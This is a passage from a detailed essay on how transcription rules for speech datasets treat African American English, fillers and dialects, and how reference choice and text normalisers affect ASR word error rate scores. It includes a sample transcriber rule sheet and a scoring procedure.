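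When between 15% and 85% of the transcripts were verbatim, the copies wrote some fillers and left out others, and the user could not control which. When only 10% were verbatim, the copies scored 2 out of 100 for finding fillers and repetitions, so the verbatim rule had almost no effect. The same pattern appeared when the copies transcribed German, although the extra training contained no German. They had apparently learned a general policy about what to write down, not just how to treat particular English words.

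The experiment tested fillers, not grammar. If grammar works the same way, a dataset in which one transcriber in ten writes "he a delivery man" would produce a recogniser that nearly always adds the "is", and an even split would produce one that adds it unpredictably. Labelling each training transcript with its style kept the score at around 80 whatever the mixture, but developers can do this only if somebody recorded which rules the transcribers followed. OpenAI trained the original Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings whose transcripts followed many different conventions.

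### Six transcripts of the same ten hours

In *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024) examined how much professional transcribers differ when they write down AAE. They compared six transcripts of about ten hours of interviews from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of recordings.

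| Transcript | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|
| CORAAL | Researchers familiar with AAE, in several rounds |
| Rev | Transcribers at the commercial firm Rev, working verbatim |
| Rev with accent tag | The same service, after the team gave the accent as "Other African American" |
| Amberscript | Transcribers whom another firm had matched to the recordings |
| Rev's recogniser | Software trained on the work of Rev's transcribers |
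| Whisper | OpenAI's recogniser |

The team used the word error rate to compare the human transcripts with each other, treating one as the reference and another as the attempt. The rates ranged from about 10% to 20%. The two Rev transcripts were the closest pair, while CORAAL and Amberscript were furthest apart, mostly because one contained words that the other lacked. A recogniser's score could change by about five percentage points depending on which human transcript was the reference.

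The team then tested how many of the differences fitted each of three explanations. Verbatim style (fillers, repetitions and restarts) accounted for the most. AAE grammar, where one transcript had an AAE form and the other its standard equivalent, came second. Shortened forms, such as "gonna" for "going to", accounted for very few. The grammar figure is probably too low, because the 17 automatic tests could not detect every feature. For example, AAE speakers can stress "stay" to give it a special meaning, but the stressed and unstressed words look the same in print. On the other hand, when one transcript has "he" and the other has "he's", the tests can't distinguish standardised grammar from a mishearing.

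Rev's human and machine transcripts resembled each other most. Heuser and colleagues attribute this to Rev's style guide, which all its transcribers learned, and the software learned from their work. A relatively small share of the differences between the Rev transcripts were verbatim and a relatively large share were grammatical, which would make sense if the guide were clear about fillers and vague about dialect. But a smaller share for fillers automatically leaves a larger share for everything else. The effect of the accent tag is also hard to interpret. The tagged version's grammar was closer to the output of Rev's recogniser than the untagged version's, but the team found parts of the pattern confusing, and some of the same people may have worked on both versions.

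Five of the seven researchers worked for Rev, and another, Tyler Kendall, co-edits CORAAL, so they were partly judging their own products. This makes their criticism of Rev's guide more credible, but it also calls for caution about their assumption that the CORAAL transcripts are usually the most accurate.

### The Rev guide and the CORAAL guide

The Rev guide that the team examined told transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". It gave no detailed guidance on grammar, so transcribers had to know American English grammar or look it up. The two halves of the instruction seldom conflict when the speaker uses standard English, but they do in a sentence like "He a delivery man". A transcriber who learned at school that this is ungrammatical will write "He's a delivery man", while one who knows AAE may leave it unchanged to maintain the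 integrity of what was spoken. Both transcriptions follow the guide, and the recogniser is trained on both kinds.

Heuser and colleagues suggested that Rev clarify the instruction and add examples. They also proposed letting customers choose whether a transcript keeps a dialect's grammar or uses standard constructions. Rev's *Style Guide References*, the firm's current explanation for customers, still contains the conflict between typing what people say "in the speaker's own words" and using American English grammar. Customers can choose between a standard transcript, which leaves out fillers, and a verbatim one, but this choice does not settle how Rev treats grammar.

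CORAAL's rules, which come from sociolinguists (researchers who study how language varies between groups of people), separate grammar from pronunciation. According to Kendall and Farrington's *CORAAL User Guide* (2018), transcribers write grammatical variants as spoken, so the corpus contains "So she run over to her bag" and "father mother house". They don't respell words to show ordinary differences of accent, such as a missing "r" or "in" for "ing". Dennis Preston proposed a similar rule to folklorists in 1982. For common shortened forms, CORAAL transcribers use a fixed list.

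| What the speaker says | CORAAL | Rev's standard transcript |
|---|---|---|
| "He a delivery man" | As spoken | Unclear |
| "gon" or "gonna" | "gonna" | May become "going to" |
| "aks" for "ask" | "aks" | Probably "ask" |
| "talmbout" for "talking about" | "talking about" | Probably "talking about" |
| "I- I- I di- didn't" | As spoken | "I didn't" |

CORAAL's list also includes "finna", a form of "fixing to" that means "about to". A police transcriber who had such a list might not have turned the jail caller's "fitna be admitted" into "fit to be admitted".

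A missing ending can reflect either grammar or pronunciation, as when "passed" sounds like "pass". In such cases, CORAAL's transcribers err on the side of standard spelling and write "the boy named Bill" even if they hear no "d". The corpus will therefore slightly undercount missing endings, but because the rule is public, a linguist counting them knows to check the audio.

CORAAL's editors wrote their rules so that people could search and browse recordings. They say the transcript stands in for the recording and is not an exact representation of the speech. A developer who trains a recogniser on the corpus inherits decisions made for searching and browsing, such as always writing "used to" in full.

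The process matters as well as the rules. In CORAAL's first version, one of two undergraduates drafted each transcript, and a graduate student in linguistics corrected it while listening to the whole recording. A third round removed names and fixed remaining inconsistencies. Transcription companies often divide a long file between several people to deliver it sooner. The transcript might then have the same interviewee saying "gonna" for the first ten minutes and "going to" for the next ten, even though their speech didn't change.

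Other organisations have written rules on the points where Rev's guide is vague. The Margaret Walker Center (2024), an archive at Jackson State University in Mississippi, gives African American Vernacular English its own entry in its guide for oral histories, separate from the entry on slang and regional expressions. The *Transcription Guidelines* of NZILBB, a language research institute in New Zealand, forbid spellings such as "skippin'" even if the speaker drops the "g". They allow a short list of contracted forms if transcribers spell each one consistently, and tell transcribers not to tidy up the speech.

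### Fillers, repetitions and stuttering

Rev's standard transcripts leave out "um", "like" and "you know", along with stutters and quickly reworded starts. This is harmless for most purposes, but it can be hard to tell filler from content. In one of Rev's own examples, a speaker says "I guess", breaks off, and continues with "I think we should go". The cleaned version keeps only the second phrase, which makes the speaker sound surer. Removing "like" is riskier still, because many people use it to introduce speech. A CORAAL interviewee says of people in Baltimore, "they be like, what up dog", and deleting "like" as filler would remove the word that introduces the quotation.

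Fillers also carry information that later software may need. In dialogue act classification, a program labels each utterance as a question, a statement, an agreement and so on. *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification* (2026) tested six such programs on three collections of conversations, with the transcripts edited in various ways. Heavy normalisation, such as removing punctuation and fillers and standardising colloquial forms, consistently made the labels worse. The effect of removing fillers alone varied more. Compilers can't foresee every use of a dataset, which is a good reason to keep fillers in the original transcripts and let each user delete them.

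Whether transcription rules keep or remove repetitions determines what counts as a correct transcript of stuttered speech. Someone dictating a message probably wants "I need a taxi" however many times they repeated the first sound, while a speech therapist needs the repetitions written down. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 speech recognisers on stuttered speech against both kinds of transcript and found that the ranking depended on which they used. They point out that most evaluations use only one reference transcript and give better scores to software that deletes the stutter.

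Leaving stutters out of training data does not reliably produce clean output. According to Wagner and colleagues, Whisper may omit a hesitation, spell it in various ways or invent one, and people who stutter face higher error rates and truncated transcripts. Keeping repetitions in the data does not insult the speakers if readers see a cleaned version. Some of the people Corden and Sainsbury interviewed in England objected to seeing a relative's stammer in print, but a published report is very different from a training file.

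### One transcript or two layers

A dataset can serve both kinds of user by storing two transcripts of each recording. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) presents one such dataset, Betthupferl, built from children's bedtime stories broadcast by Bavarian public radio. It has four hours of speech in Franconian, Bavarian and Alemannic dialects, and half an hour in Standard German for comparison.

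None of the dialects has a widely used spelling. The transcriber, a native speaker of Standard German and a Bavarian dialect, improvised spellings for the first layer based on how Standard German letters sound. The second layer is a Standard German translation that stays close to the first. In one sentence, "da Mathilda ihr" before the word for "coin" (literally "the Mathilda her coin") becomes "Mathildas" in the Standard German layer. Later in the sentence, a character's threat to show the others where Barthel fetches the cider becomes a plainer idiom.

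Transcription took five to eight minutes for each minute of dialect and three to five for each minute of Standard German. At that rate, the 241 minutes of dialect took between 20 and 32 hours, and a 1,000-hour dataset would take 5,000 to 8,000 hours. The speakers were professionals reading scripts aloud, so spontaneous conversation would probably take longer.

On average, 57% of the words in a sentence differed between the layers, nearly always in spelling. In a sample that the team examined closely, 47% of words differed because of pronunciation or word endings, and 45% were identical. About 2% differed in vocabulary and about 1% in word order. A single layer in Standard German would therefore have preserved most of the vocabulary and lost mainly accent and a few grammatical constructions. Those constructions are widespread, however. In 29% of sentences, for example, the dialect layer puts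 an article before a name ("the Mathilda") where the standard layer has none.

The grammatical differences matter when developers test a recogniser. In the sample, the largest version of Whisper usually kept the article, and the annotators judged 77% of the words affected by this difference to be valid alternatives to the Standard German layer and only 13% to be errors. If the Standard German layer had been the only reference, all the valid alternatives would have counted as mistakes, though the speakers had said them. Whisper's output was still closer to Standard German overall. Two other families of recogniser, which match sounds to letters more directly, produced spellings closer to the dialect layer.

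The main weakness of the dialect layer is that one person invented its spellings. Another transcriber, or the same one a year later, might have spelled the words differently. She also came from Upper Bavaria and had to transcribe dialects from six other regions. The layer is a good record of what the speakers said, but a recogniser trained to reproduce it would partly learn her spelling.

The standard layer has a different weakness, because translation, like any other way of representing speech, involves judgements about the speakers. Bucholtz found an example in the anthropologist Michael Moerman's transcript of a Thai court hearing. A witness and a lawyer used the same Thai word about the same houses, but in the English translation the witness passed "a lot of" houses and the lawyer asked about "many", which made the witness sound colloquial and the lawyer formal. Anyone writing a standard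 layer should translate a word the same way whoever says it, unless the meaning differs.

Speakers of German dialects have told researchers that they would like software that works for their dialects, with output in Standard German, in dialect, or in both. Developers can offer this choice if the data has two transcription layers, one that keeps the speaker's own words and grammar in standard spelling and one that is standardised. If the budget covers only one, it should be the first, because a person or a program can produce the standardised version from it later. Recovering the speaker's words from a standardised version requires listening to the recording again.

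### Languages with no settled spelling

That advice depends on a standard spelling that fits the dialect, as English spelling more or less fits AAE. About 450 million people speak a variety of Arabic natively, but they mostly learn to write Modern Standard Arabic, whose grammar and vocabulary differ from everyday speech. Transcribers of Arabic dialects have to improvise spellings or move the text towards the standard language.

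Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues (2026) gathered 31 Arabic speech datasets into one framework, Arab Voices, and found that the datasets labelled dialects in incompatible ways, some by country, some by broad region and some by language code. Many included little or no information about speakers' age, education or background. The team kept each original transcript in one field and put a lightly normalised version in another for analysis and scoring, so later users can undo any change they disagree with. Unlike the two layers in Betthupferl, both fields contain the same dialect words, and the team made the second without listening to the recordings again.

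They also ran software over the transcripts to estimate how dialectal each one was. This can reveal datasets that are labelled as dialect but whose transcripts look like Modern Standard Arabic. Such a mismatch is a warning, but it doesn't prove that transcribers rewrote the speech, because Arabic speakers often move towards the standard language themselves, especially in broadcasts. Somebody has to listen to a sample of the recordings to find out whether the speakers or the transcribers standardised the language.

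*Investigating Transcription Normalization in the Faetar ASR Benchmark* (2025) describes an attempt to choose one official form for each word in Faetar, a minority language of southern Italy that people seldom write. The starting point was a set of phonetic transcriptions in which one word could appear in several forms, and each form was replaced with a single dictionary headword. This did not make the recogniser's task easier overall, because the headwords were too far removed from the sounds, which did more harm than the variation in the phonetic transcriptions. A spelling for a new dataset should therefore stay close enough to pronunciation for a learner, human or machine, to guess one from the other.

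The spelling must also show distinctions that change the meaning. Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, distinguishes words by high, middle and low tones, so a transcript without tone marks merges words that speakers keep apart. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, use this example to argue that technical choices act as language policy even when nobody has written a policy. Such choices include imposing standard spelling over local spellings and using a single reference transcript for speech that has several legitimate written forms. The researchers want the communities concerned to help design the rules and judge the errors. Their paper sets out a framework and does not test it, but there are practical as well as political reasons to ask speakers about spelling, since they will have to read the output.

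### Consistency and Bucholtz's objection

The points so far support consistent rules, but Bucholtz has long warned against the idea that transcripts can be made uniform. Her 2007 article treats inconsistency in transcripts generally, not only in spelling, as variation to be understood. She calls accuracy an important but ultimately impossible goal.

Bucholtz's most persuasive example is her own mistake. In 1996 she presented an interview with a teenager, Fred, who appeared to declare without hesitation that she and her friends were nerds, liked it and got good grades. Bucholtz called this "the nerd manifesto". Years later she replayed the tape and was horrified to find that she had been questioning Fred throughout, asking "You're the nerds?" and whether they called themselves that. Fred had answered that they didn't always say it, had added "I don't know, maybe", and after "good grades" had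 paused for over a second and said "Mostly". Each sentence in the first transcript was close to something Fred said, but Bucholtz had partly created the confident speech.

She also shows how hard it is to predict which details matter. John Du Bois once left out the brackets that mark overlapping speech to make short examples easier to read. After publication he realised that people seem to overlap more when giving opinions, a pattern his examples hid. Readers could recover the brackets only because the full transcripts were public.

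Four scholars answered Bucholtz in the same journal, and none of them defended uniformity. Mondada, in *Transcript variations and the indexicality of transcribing practices*, treats variation as a normal and permanent part of transcription, since a transcript keeps changing as the transcriber listens again. *Narrative, interaction, or both* goes further and recommends varying the method deliberately, because stories and conversations blend in real talk and need different treatment. Jaffe (2007), in *Variability in transcription and the complexities of representation, authority and voice*, considers what each choice can imply about a speaker's identity. *Transcription — the extended directions of data histories* places transcripts in a longer chain of processing, publishing and changing technology. In *Reply*, Bucholtz (2007) traces most variation to the commitments and goals of the people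 transcribing.

A linguist who finds "gonna" and "going to" in the same interview can ask who typed each one and why, but speech recognition software only learns a mixture of the two. A note disclosing transcription choices reaches people who read the article or download the dataset, but not the person whose words a phone changes during dictation, or the person who receives the message.

Bucholtz's position and the needs of training data are easier to reconcile than they seem. She wants transcribers to know what they are choosing, state it, and stop presenting the result as neutral. A written rule does this better than the instincts of several hundred transcribers working alone. Consistent rules also don't require uniform speech. "Write the verb only if you hear it" preserves a speaker's own variation between "she happy" and "she's happy", while the equally consistent rule "Always write the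 verb" erases it. Consistency makes a good rule more effective and a bad one more harmful, so it can't replace choosing the rule carefully.

Writing any rule still means deciding in advance which details to keep, and Du Bois's brackets suggest that some of those decisions will be wrong. The best protection is to keep the audio, with the speakers' permission, so that somebody can transcribe it again under different rules. Bucholtz could correct her account of Fred because she still had the tape.

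### A sample rule sheet

The following sheet is for English conversation in which some speakers use AAE. A team working on another dialect would replace the examples.

1. Write what each speaker said. These transcripts will train and test speech recognition software, so an improvement you make here becomes an error in the software.
2. Finish your first draft before you look at any machine transcript or earlier version.
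3. Keep the speaker's grammar and add nothing: "he a delivery man", "she be working", "they kids", "between you and I". This applies to everyone on the recording, including the interviewer.
4. Use ordinary spelling for pronunciation: "working", "that", "ask", "going to", "because".
5. For dialect words without an ordinary spelling, such as "finna", use the word list. If a word is missing, ask the coordinator, who will add it with the date.
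6. If you can't hear whether a word has its ending, write the standard form and mark it: "he passed[?] the house".
7. Keep fillers, repetitions and restarts. Write fillers only as "um" or "uh", and show a break with a hyphen: "I- I di- didn't". Treat a stutter the same way.
8. Put a doubtful word in slashes, as in "/house/". If you can't make a passage out after several attempts, write "[unintelligible]" with its start and end times.
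9. Check who said each line in a separate pass.
10. Do not edit this file for readability. An editor who knows the dialect will write the readable version in a second file, where "she be working" might become "she's usually working".

Rule 2 follows the procedure in *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026), a study of recordings from online Spanish lessons. Its transcribers worked on about 45 minutes of audio without looking at the video service's automatic transcripts, so they could not copy the omissions, word choices or speaker labels in them. Correcting a machine draft is cheaper, but a tired transcriber will leave in a plausible "is" that the machine added and the speaker never said.

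Rule 4 requires full forms such as "going to", whereas CORAAL's transcribers write "gonna" if they hear it. Either choice would work, since shortened forms caused very few of the differences in the ten hours of interviews, but with full forms nobody has to judge how casually a speaker talked. Rule 6 keeps CORAAL's preference for standard spelling but has transcribers mark doubtful cases so that researchers can count or exclude them.

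Before the sheet is put into use, two transcribers should apply it separately to the same half hour of speech and compare the results. They need training if one of them misheard, and the sheet needs another example if they heard the same thing but wrote it differently. Some disagreements will remain, and the dataset can store both hearings. The three researchers who made a well-known set of telephone transcripts worked separately, then met to reconcile their versions, and kept alternative hearings when none was clearly right.

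### What a dataset should publish

The rule sheet is the most useful thing to publish and costs nothing extra. Privacy is no obstacle: the team behind *Beyond Aggregate WER* restricts access to its classroom transcripts but has released its guidelines and scoring scripts. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) offers a fuller set of questions for dataset creators, with templates, based on a review of 220 speech datasets and 178 studies. For bias in transcription, these facts matter most:

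| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Transcribers | How many there were, which varieties they speak or know well, how the team tested them and what it paid |
| Working method | Whether each person heard the whole recording or a section, and whether they started from a machine draft |
| Rules | The full guide and word list, with version numbers |
| Omissions | What transcribers left unmarked, such as fillers, laughter or tone, and what editors cut or bleeped out |
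| Checking | The number of rounds, who did them, and how far two transcribers differed on the same audio |
| Speakers | Region, age and other background they agreed to share, and who decided on the dialect label |
| Changes | What each new release corrected |

The row on omissions prevents the common mistake of assuming that a sound missing from a transcript didn't occur. If one set of transcripts marks laughter and another ignores it, a developer who combines them teaches the software that laughter sometimes counts and sometimes doesn't. A note of what each set covers lets the developer treat the second as incomplete. CORAAL's editors replaced names with tones and, when they removed a graphic personal story from one interview, recorded the cut in the file that describes the recordings. The newspaper that cut 67 lines from JM's turn didn't tell its readers.

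Dialect labels need explaining because they can cover many ways of speaking. In *Managing Sociolinguistic Data with the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL)*, Kendall and Farrington use "African American Language" for every variety used in African American communities, across differences of age, class, region and education. A dataset with that label might contain hundreds of null copulas, as in "he a delivery man", or hardly any. A developer who needs to know whether a recogniser will handle such sentences should look for them in the transcripts and then play the recordings.

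The record of changes matters because transcripts change when people copy them. Bucholtz compared a published transcript of a story by an African American girl called Leona with another scholar's reformatted version, and counted 23 differences beyond his deliberate, consistent changes. Eleven were changes in spacing, and she thinks the publisher's staff probably introduced most of the 23. Few affected the meaning, but one deleted an "and" that helped to mark the structure of the story. Many more people handle datasets. CORAAL's third release changed every transcript file then available, and the editors explained why and advised users to replace their old copies. They also listed corrections as small as changing "this that and a third" to "this that and the third" in four places. By 2023 the corpus had grown to more than 220 speakers, so a researcher who quotes a score on it needs to give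 the version as well as the name.

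## Scoring a speech recogniser against a reference transcript

Word error rate (WER) counts every difference from the reference transcript as a mistake, so a recogniser's score depends on the rules the transcribers followed. When a speaker uses dialect grammar, those rules can also determine which of two recognisers scores better.

### One remark, two references

Take two recognisers, one that writes JM's remark about the police exactly as he said it and one that adds "are", as the newspaper did:

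| Recogniser's output | Reference: JM's own words (7 words) | Reference: the newspaper's version (8 words) |
|---|---|---|
| "I mean police always messing with me" | 0% | 1 deletion: 1/8 = 12.5% |
| "I mean police are always messing with me" | 1 insertion: 1/7 = 14.3% | 0% |

Changing the reference reverses the ranking of the same two recognisers on the same recording. A developer who used the newspaper's version as the reference would choose the recogniser that rewrites JM's grammar, because it would score better.

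The same thing happens with habitual *be*. If the reference is "he be working", a recogniser that writes "he is working" gets one word in three wrong, a WER of 33%. If the transcriber standardised the reference to "he is working", a recogniser that writes "he be working" gets the 33%. Standardising also changes the meaning here, but WER counts this substitution the same as writing "a" for "the".

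In a longer recording, a few such places can decide a close comparison. Suppose a reference in the speaker's own grammar has 1,000 words, and the speaker left out "is" or "are" 15 times. Recogniser A misrecognises 80 words but never adds a verb, while recogniser B misrecognises 70 and adds all 15 verbs. A's error rate is 8.0% and B's is 8.5%. If the transcriber had put the 15 verbs into the reference, it would have 1,015 words, and the error rates would be 9.4% for A and 6.9% for B.

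### What text normalisers merge

Two correct transcripts of the same speech can look different, so before scoring, developers usually run the reference and the output through a text normaliser, software that rewrites both to a common form. OpenAI released one with Whisper, and its rules are public.

The paper that introduced Whisper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), lists twelve steps for standardising English transcripts before scoring. They remove punctuation, anything in brackets, and six hesitation sounds such as "uh" and "um". They also expand contractions, turn spelled-out numbers into figures and change British spellings to American ones. The researchers wanted to count an error only when the recogniser got a word wrong, not when it formatted the word differently. They called the method imperfect and warned that it would sometimes produce unexpected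 results.

The code that OpenAI (2022) published contains the exact list of words that the normaliser merges. Applying it by hand to some short phrases gives these error counts:

| Reference | Recogniser's output | Errors without the normaliser | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "um I know" | "I know" | 1 | 0 |
| "it's gonna be here" | "it's going to be here" | 2 | 0 |
| "y'all know" | "you all know" | 2 | 0 |
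| "gon forget this" | "going to forget this" | 2 | 2 |
| "he a delivery man" | "he's a delivery man" | 1 | 1 |
| "he be working" | "he is working" | 1 | 1 |
| "folks ain't going" | "folks aren't going" | 1 | 2 |

The list covers shortened forms that many English speakers use, such as "gonna", "wanna" and "gotta". It also includes "imma", which becomes "I am going to", but not "finna" or "gon". JM said both "gonna" and "gon" for "going to" in the same broadcast, and a difference in spelling would count as an error for "gon" but not for "gonna". The normaliser has no rule for a missing "is" or "are", or for habitual *be*.

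The result for "ain't" looks like an accident. The normaliser only removes the apostrophe from "ain't" but splits "aren't" into "are not", so substituting either for the other counts as one error before normalising and two afterwards. If the reference has "aren't" where the speaker said "ain't", the normaliser doubles the penalty for a recogniser that correctly writes "ain't".

Removing hesitation sounds can hide real mistakes too. The six sounds include "mhm", which often means "yes". If a suspect answers a police officer's question with "mhm" and the recogniser leaves it out, the score does not change.

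The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of recognisers, uses an extended copy of the normaliser from Hugging Face (2022), a company that hosts AI models. The copy removes more sounds, including "ah", "huh" and "em". Because the software ignores the apostrophe, it also deletes "'em" from "tell 'em", so a recogniser loses no points for omitting that pronoun. The longer list still does not account for dialect grammar.

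The Whisper team normalised transcripts in other languages much less thoroughly than English ones, using only basic steps such as removing punctuation and capital letters. It said it lacked the linguistic knowledge to write proper rules for every language.

Adding dialect grammar to the normaliser would be easy but unwise. A rule that deleted every "is" and "are" from both texts would give both versions of JM's remark a score of 0%, so the score would no longer show which recogniser had changed his words. A rule that merged "be" with "is" would hide a change of meaning. Pronunciation is different, because a reference in ordinary spelling does not record it. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, describe how this affects scores against CORAAL's transcripts. A recogniser is marked wrong for adding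 "is", but also for writing "tes" when the speaker said "tes", because the transcriber wrote "test". From a first look at the output, they suspect that wav2vec 2.0, which turns sounds into letters fairly directly, is often marked wrong in this second way. A normaliser could reasonably merge "tes" with "test".

### Separating content from style

Wagner and colleagues measured how much the choice of reference contributes to WER when dialect is not the issue. They took a verbatim and a cleaned reference for each recording and scored one against the other, as if it were a recogniser's output. The two differed by 3.7% on TED-LIUM, a collection of TED talks, and by 12.1% on AMI, a collection of recorded meetings. Both references contain all the content words, so neither is wrong. The gap is larger for meetings because people hesitate and repeat themselves more there than in rehearsed talks.

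When the team scored Whisper on the TED talks, its WER was 5.7% with one reference and 7.3% with the other. To separate this effect from real mistakes, the team split the WER into two parts:

Content loss rate = words of the cleaned reference that are missing from the output / words in the cleaned reference

Style = WER − content loss rate

On the TED talks, Whisper's content loss was 3.8% regardless of the reference. On the meetings, differences in style accounted for about 60% of the reported word error rate (WER). Most of the counted errors there were differences over things like "um", so a customer who wants readable minutes would get a much better product than the WER suggests.

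The 60% is probably somewhat too high as an estimate of harmless differences, because the subtraction counts every inserted word as style. If a witness says "I took it" and the recogniser writes "I never took it", all three reference words are present, so content loss is zero and the whole 33% WER counts as style. Invented words are a practical concern because, according to OpenAI's documentation, Whisper sometimes writes text that nobody spoke.

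Wagner and colleagues also used their style labels, or tags, to train a version of Whisper that produces verbatim or cleaned transcripts on request. On English recordings full of hesitations, the model had a WER of 4.0% against verbatim references in verbatim mode and 9.4% against cleaned references in cleaned mode. Without a tag, its WER was 5.5% against the verbatim references and 18.8% against the cleaned ones. With such a model, developers can score each output against a reference in the same style.

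Whisper already had most of the ability. In one test, the team trained only the tags and other new markers and left the rest of the model unchanged. The model's score for finding hesitations in German rose from 10 to 79 out of 100, although all the verbatim training data was in English. Similarly, a recogniser that writes "he's a delivery man" may have detected that the speaker said no "is", but added it because its training transcripts usually had one. This is a guess, since the experiment did not involve grammar.

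A tag for dialect grammar would let people choose whether to see their own grammar or standard English, a choice Heuser and colleagues suggested Rev should give its customers. The tag would need training recordings with both kinds of transcript. Wagner and colleagues produced their cleaned transcripts by having a language model, GPT-4o, remove fillers and repetitions from verbatim ones. GPT-4o could standardise AAE transcripts in the same way, but someone who knows the dialect would need to check the results, because GPT-4o would have to choose a translation for each habitual *be*. Wagner and colleagues also trained their own model to restore a verbatim transcript from a cleaned one by inserting what was missing. That method would not recover a null copula from standardised text, because doing so requires removing a word.

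### Accepting more than one wording

A developer can accept several references instead of choosing one. McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, used 16 hours of American podcasts and 10 hours of companies' earnings calls, with speakers from many countries. Rev's transcribers made a verbatim transcript and a lightly edited one for each recording. The team aligned the two and let a recogniser match either wherever they differed.

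Normalising the transcripts reduced the measured errors less than accepting either transcript did. OpenAI's commercial recogniser had a word error rate of 11.2% against the verbatim podcast transcripts. Removing fillers brought this down to 10.4%, and Whisper's normaliser brought it to 10.3%. Further rules for stutters, repetitions and phrases such as "you know" brought it to 9.2%, compared with 5.5% when either transcript was accepted. The rules missed long repetitions, for example, and passages where people talked over each other and the recogniser skipped some of the words.

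The team also calculated a score using only the stretches where both transcripts agreed, which they call the gold WER. The results for the earnings calls show how far a ranking can depend on the reference:

| Recogniser | Verbatim reference | Edited reference | Either accepted | Only where both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13.1% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| Rev, verbatim setting | 7.7% | 14.6% | 6.4% | 5.9% |
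| Rev, edited setting | 14.1% | 5.4% | 5.3% | 4.6% |

With a single reference, Rev's recogniser scores better than OpenAI's if its setting matches the style of the transcript, but OpenAI's scores better when style does not affect the score. McNamara and colleagues conclude that Rev's was better at reproducing a style and OpenAI's at capturing what people said. They worked for Rev, so they had no reason to favour this conclusion. The systems are from 2024 and the ranking is out of date, but the effect of the reference does not depend on which recognisers are compared.

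The fall in WER from 11.2% to 5.5% is partly built into the method, because accepting another wording cannot raise the WER if the scoring software finds the best match. If one transcriber misheard a word, a recogniser that makes the same mistake is now marked correct, and McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that their method can hide human errors in this way. Mixing two transcripts word by word also allows sentences that neither transcriber wrote, such as "i'm guessing this is i'm imagine you had to guess", so the team required recognisers to match whole stretches from one transcript or the other. The gold WER avoids some of these problems, but it leaves out the passages where two people disagreed, which are likely to include the hardest ones to hear. In the podcasts it still covered about 93% of the words.

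Dialect grammar raises a bigger problem. If the two references were JM's own words and the newspaper's version, both recognisers would score 0% and the reversed ranking would disappear. But a recogniser that rewrote every AAE speaker as standard English would also score 0%, and the gold WER would skip each place where it did this. So although the method is fair to different styles, it would hide the bias it was supposed to remove. If a speaker said "he be working", it would accept a sentence with a different meaning.

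A developer can control this by choosing the alternatives one at a time. In *asr_eval*, Sedukhin and Kostin (2026) describe a notation for writing these options into the reference. A word alone in curly brackets is optional, and a vertical line separates equally good wordings. A wildcard symbol marks unintelligible speech, and the scoring software accepts anything there. Annotators can also flag an option as acceptable but slightly wrong, so the same reference can produce both a strict and a lenient score.

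In this notation, JM's remark with a hesitation added might be "{um} I mean police always messing with me". A recogniser is not penalised for leaving out the bracketed "um", but it is penalised for adding "are". An annotator who also wanted a lenient score could mark "are" as an acceptable addition, and the difference between the two scores would show how often the recogniser made such additions.

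Sedukhin and Kostin also found that a score can improve for the wrong reason. They rewrote the references of a Russian test set to allow alternatives, trained a recogniser further on data from the same source, and compared the new scores with those from ordinary normalising. The two sets of scores did not change in step during training. They infer that the recogniser's apparent progress in understanding speech came partly from learning the habits of that dataset's annotators. The same could happen with AAE if a company trains a recogniser on standardised AAE transcripts and tests it on others from the same transcribers. Its WER for AAE speakers would fall partly because it had learned to rewrite their speech.

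### Where dialect grammar falls in the split

Wagner and colleagues designed the split between content and style for fillers and repetitions, and did not test it on dialect. The definitions are simple enough to apply by hand, treating the reference in each row as the cleaned one:

| Reference | Recogniser's output | WER | Content loss | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JM's words | Adds "are" | 14.3% | 0% | 14.3% |
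| The newspaper's version | JM's words | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| "he be working" | "he is working" | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| "he is working" | "he be working" | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| "she been married" | "she has been married" | 33.3% | 0% | 33.3% |

In the first row, adding "are" counts as style, which is defensible as far as meaning goes because JM's complaint is the same with or without the verb. But a developer who ignores style differences as harmless will also ignore the standardising of JM's grammar.

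The second row is worse because JM never said "are", yet a recogniser that correctly leaves it out is scored as losing content. If the company's references are standardised, the content-loss figure, which is supposed to show real failures, will make a faithful recogniser appear to miss words, mainly for speakers of dialect. Content loss is independent of style only if the two references contain the same content words, as the pairs made by Wagner and colleagues did, and a standardised reference breaks that condition.

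The split between content and style classifies habitual *be* correctly if the reference is faithful, because replacing "be" with "is" does lose content. If the reference is standardised, the split counts a correctly transcribed "be" as a content error. It misclassifies stressed "been" even with a faithful reference. Adding "has" to "she been married" wrongly suggests that the marriage is over, but the change counts as style because the recogniser has kept all three words and added one.

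A small difference in spelling can also change whether an error counts as style or content loss. Wagner and colleagues lower-case the text and remove punctuation before scoring, but do not describe expanding contractions. If the reference is "he a delivery man" and the output is "he is a delivery man", the extra word counts as style. If the output is "he's a delivery man", removing the apostrophe leaves "hes" where the reference has "he", and the same correction counts as 25% content loss. Running Whisper's normaliser first would turn "he's" into "he is", so the error would count as style again.

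Separating missing words from added words is still useful for fillers, and developers who report the two separately should keep doing so. Dialect grammar needs its own count, because whether a change matters depends on the particular word, which a rule based on missing and added words can't take into account.

### A scoring procedure

The following steps are for a recogniser that people who speak AAE will use. Another dialect would need its own list of features.

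1. Use a reference that keeps the speakers' grammar, such as one made with the sample rule sheet for transcribers. If the product is supposed to write standard English, make a second reference for that purpose. Report the two scores side by side and do not average them.
2. Check the reference. Take 100 random sentences in which it has "is" or "are" and ask someone who knows the dialect to listen for the verb. An added verb looks perfectly normal on the page, so reading the transcript will not reveal it.
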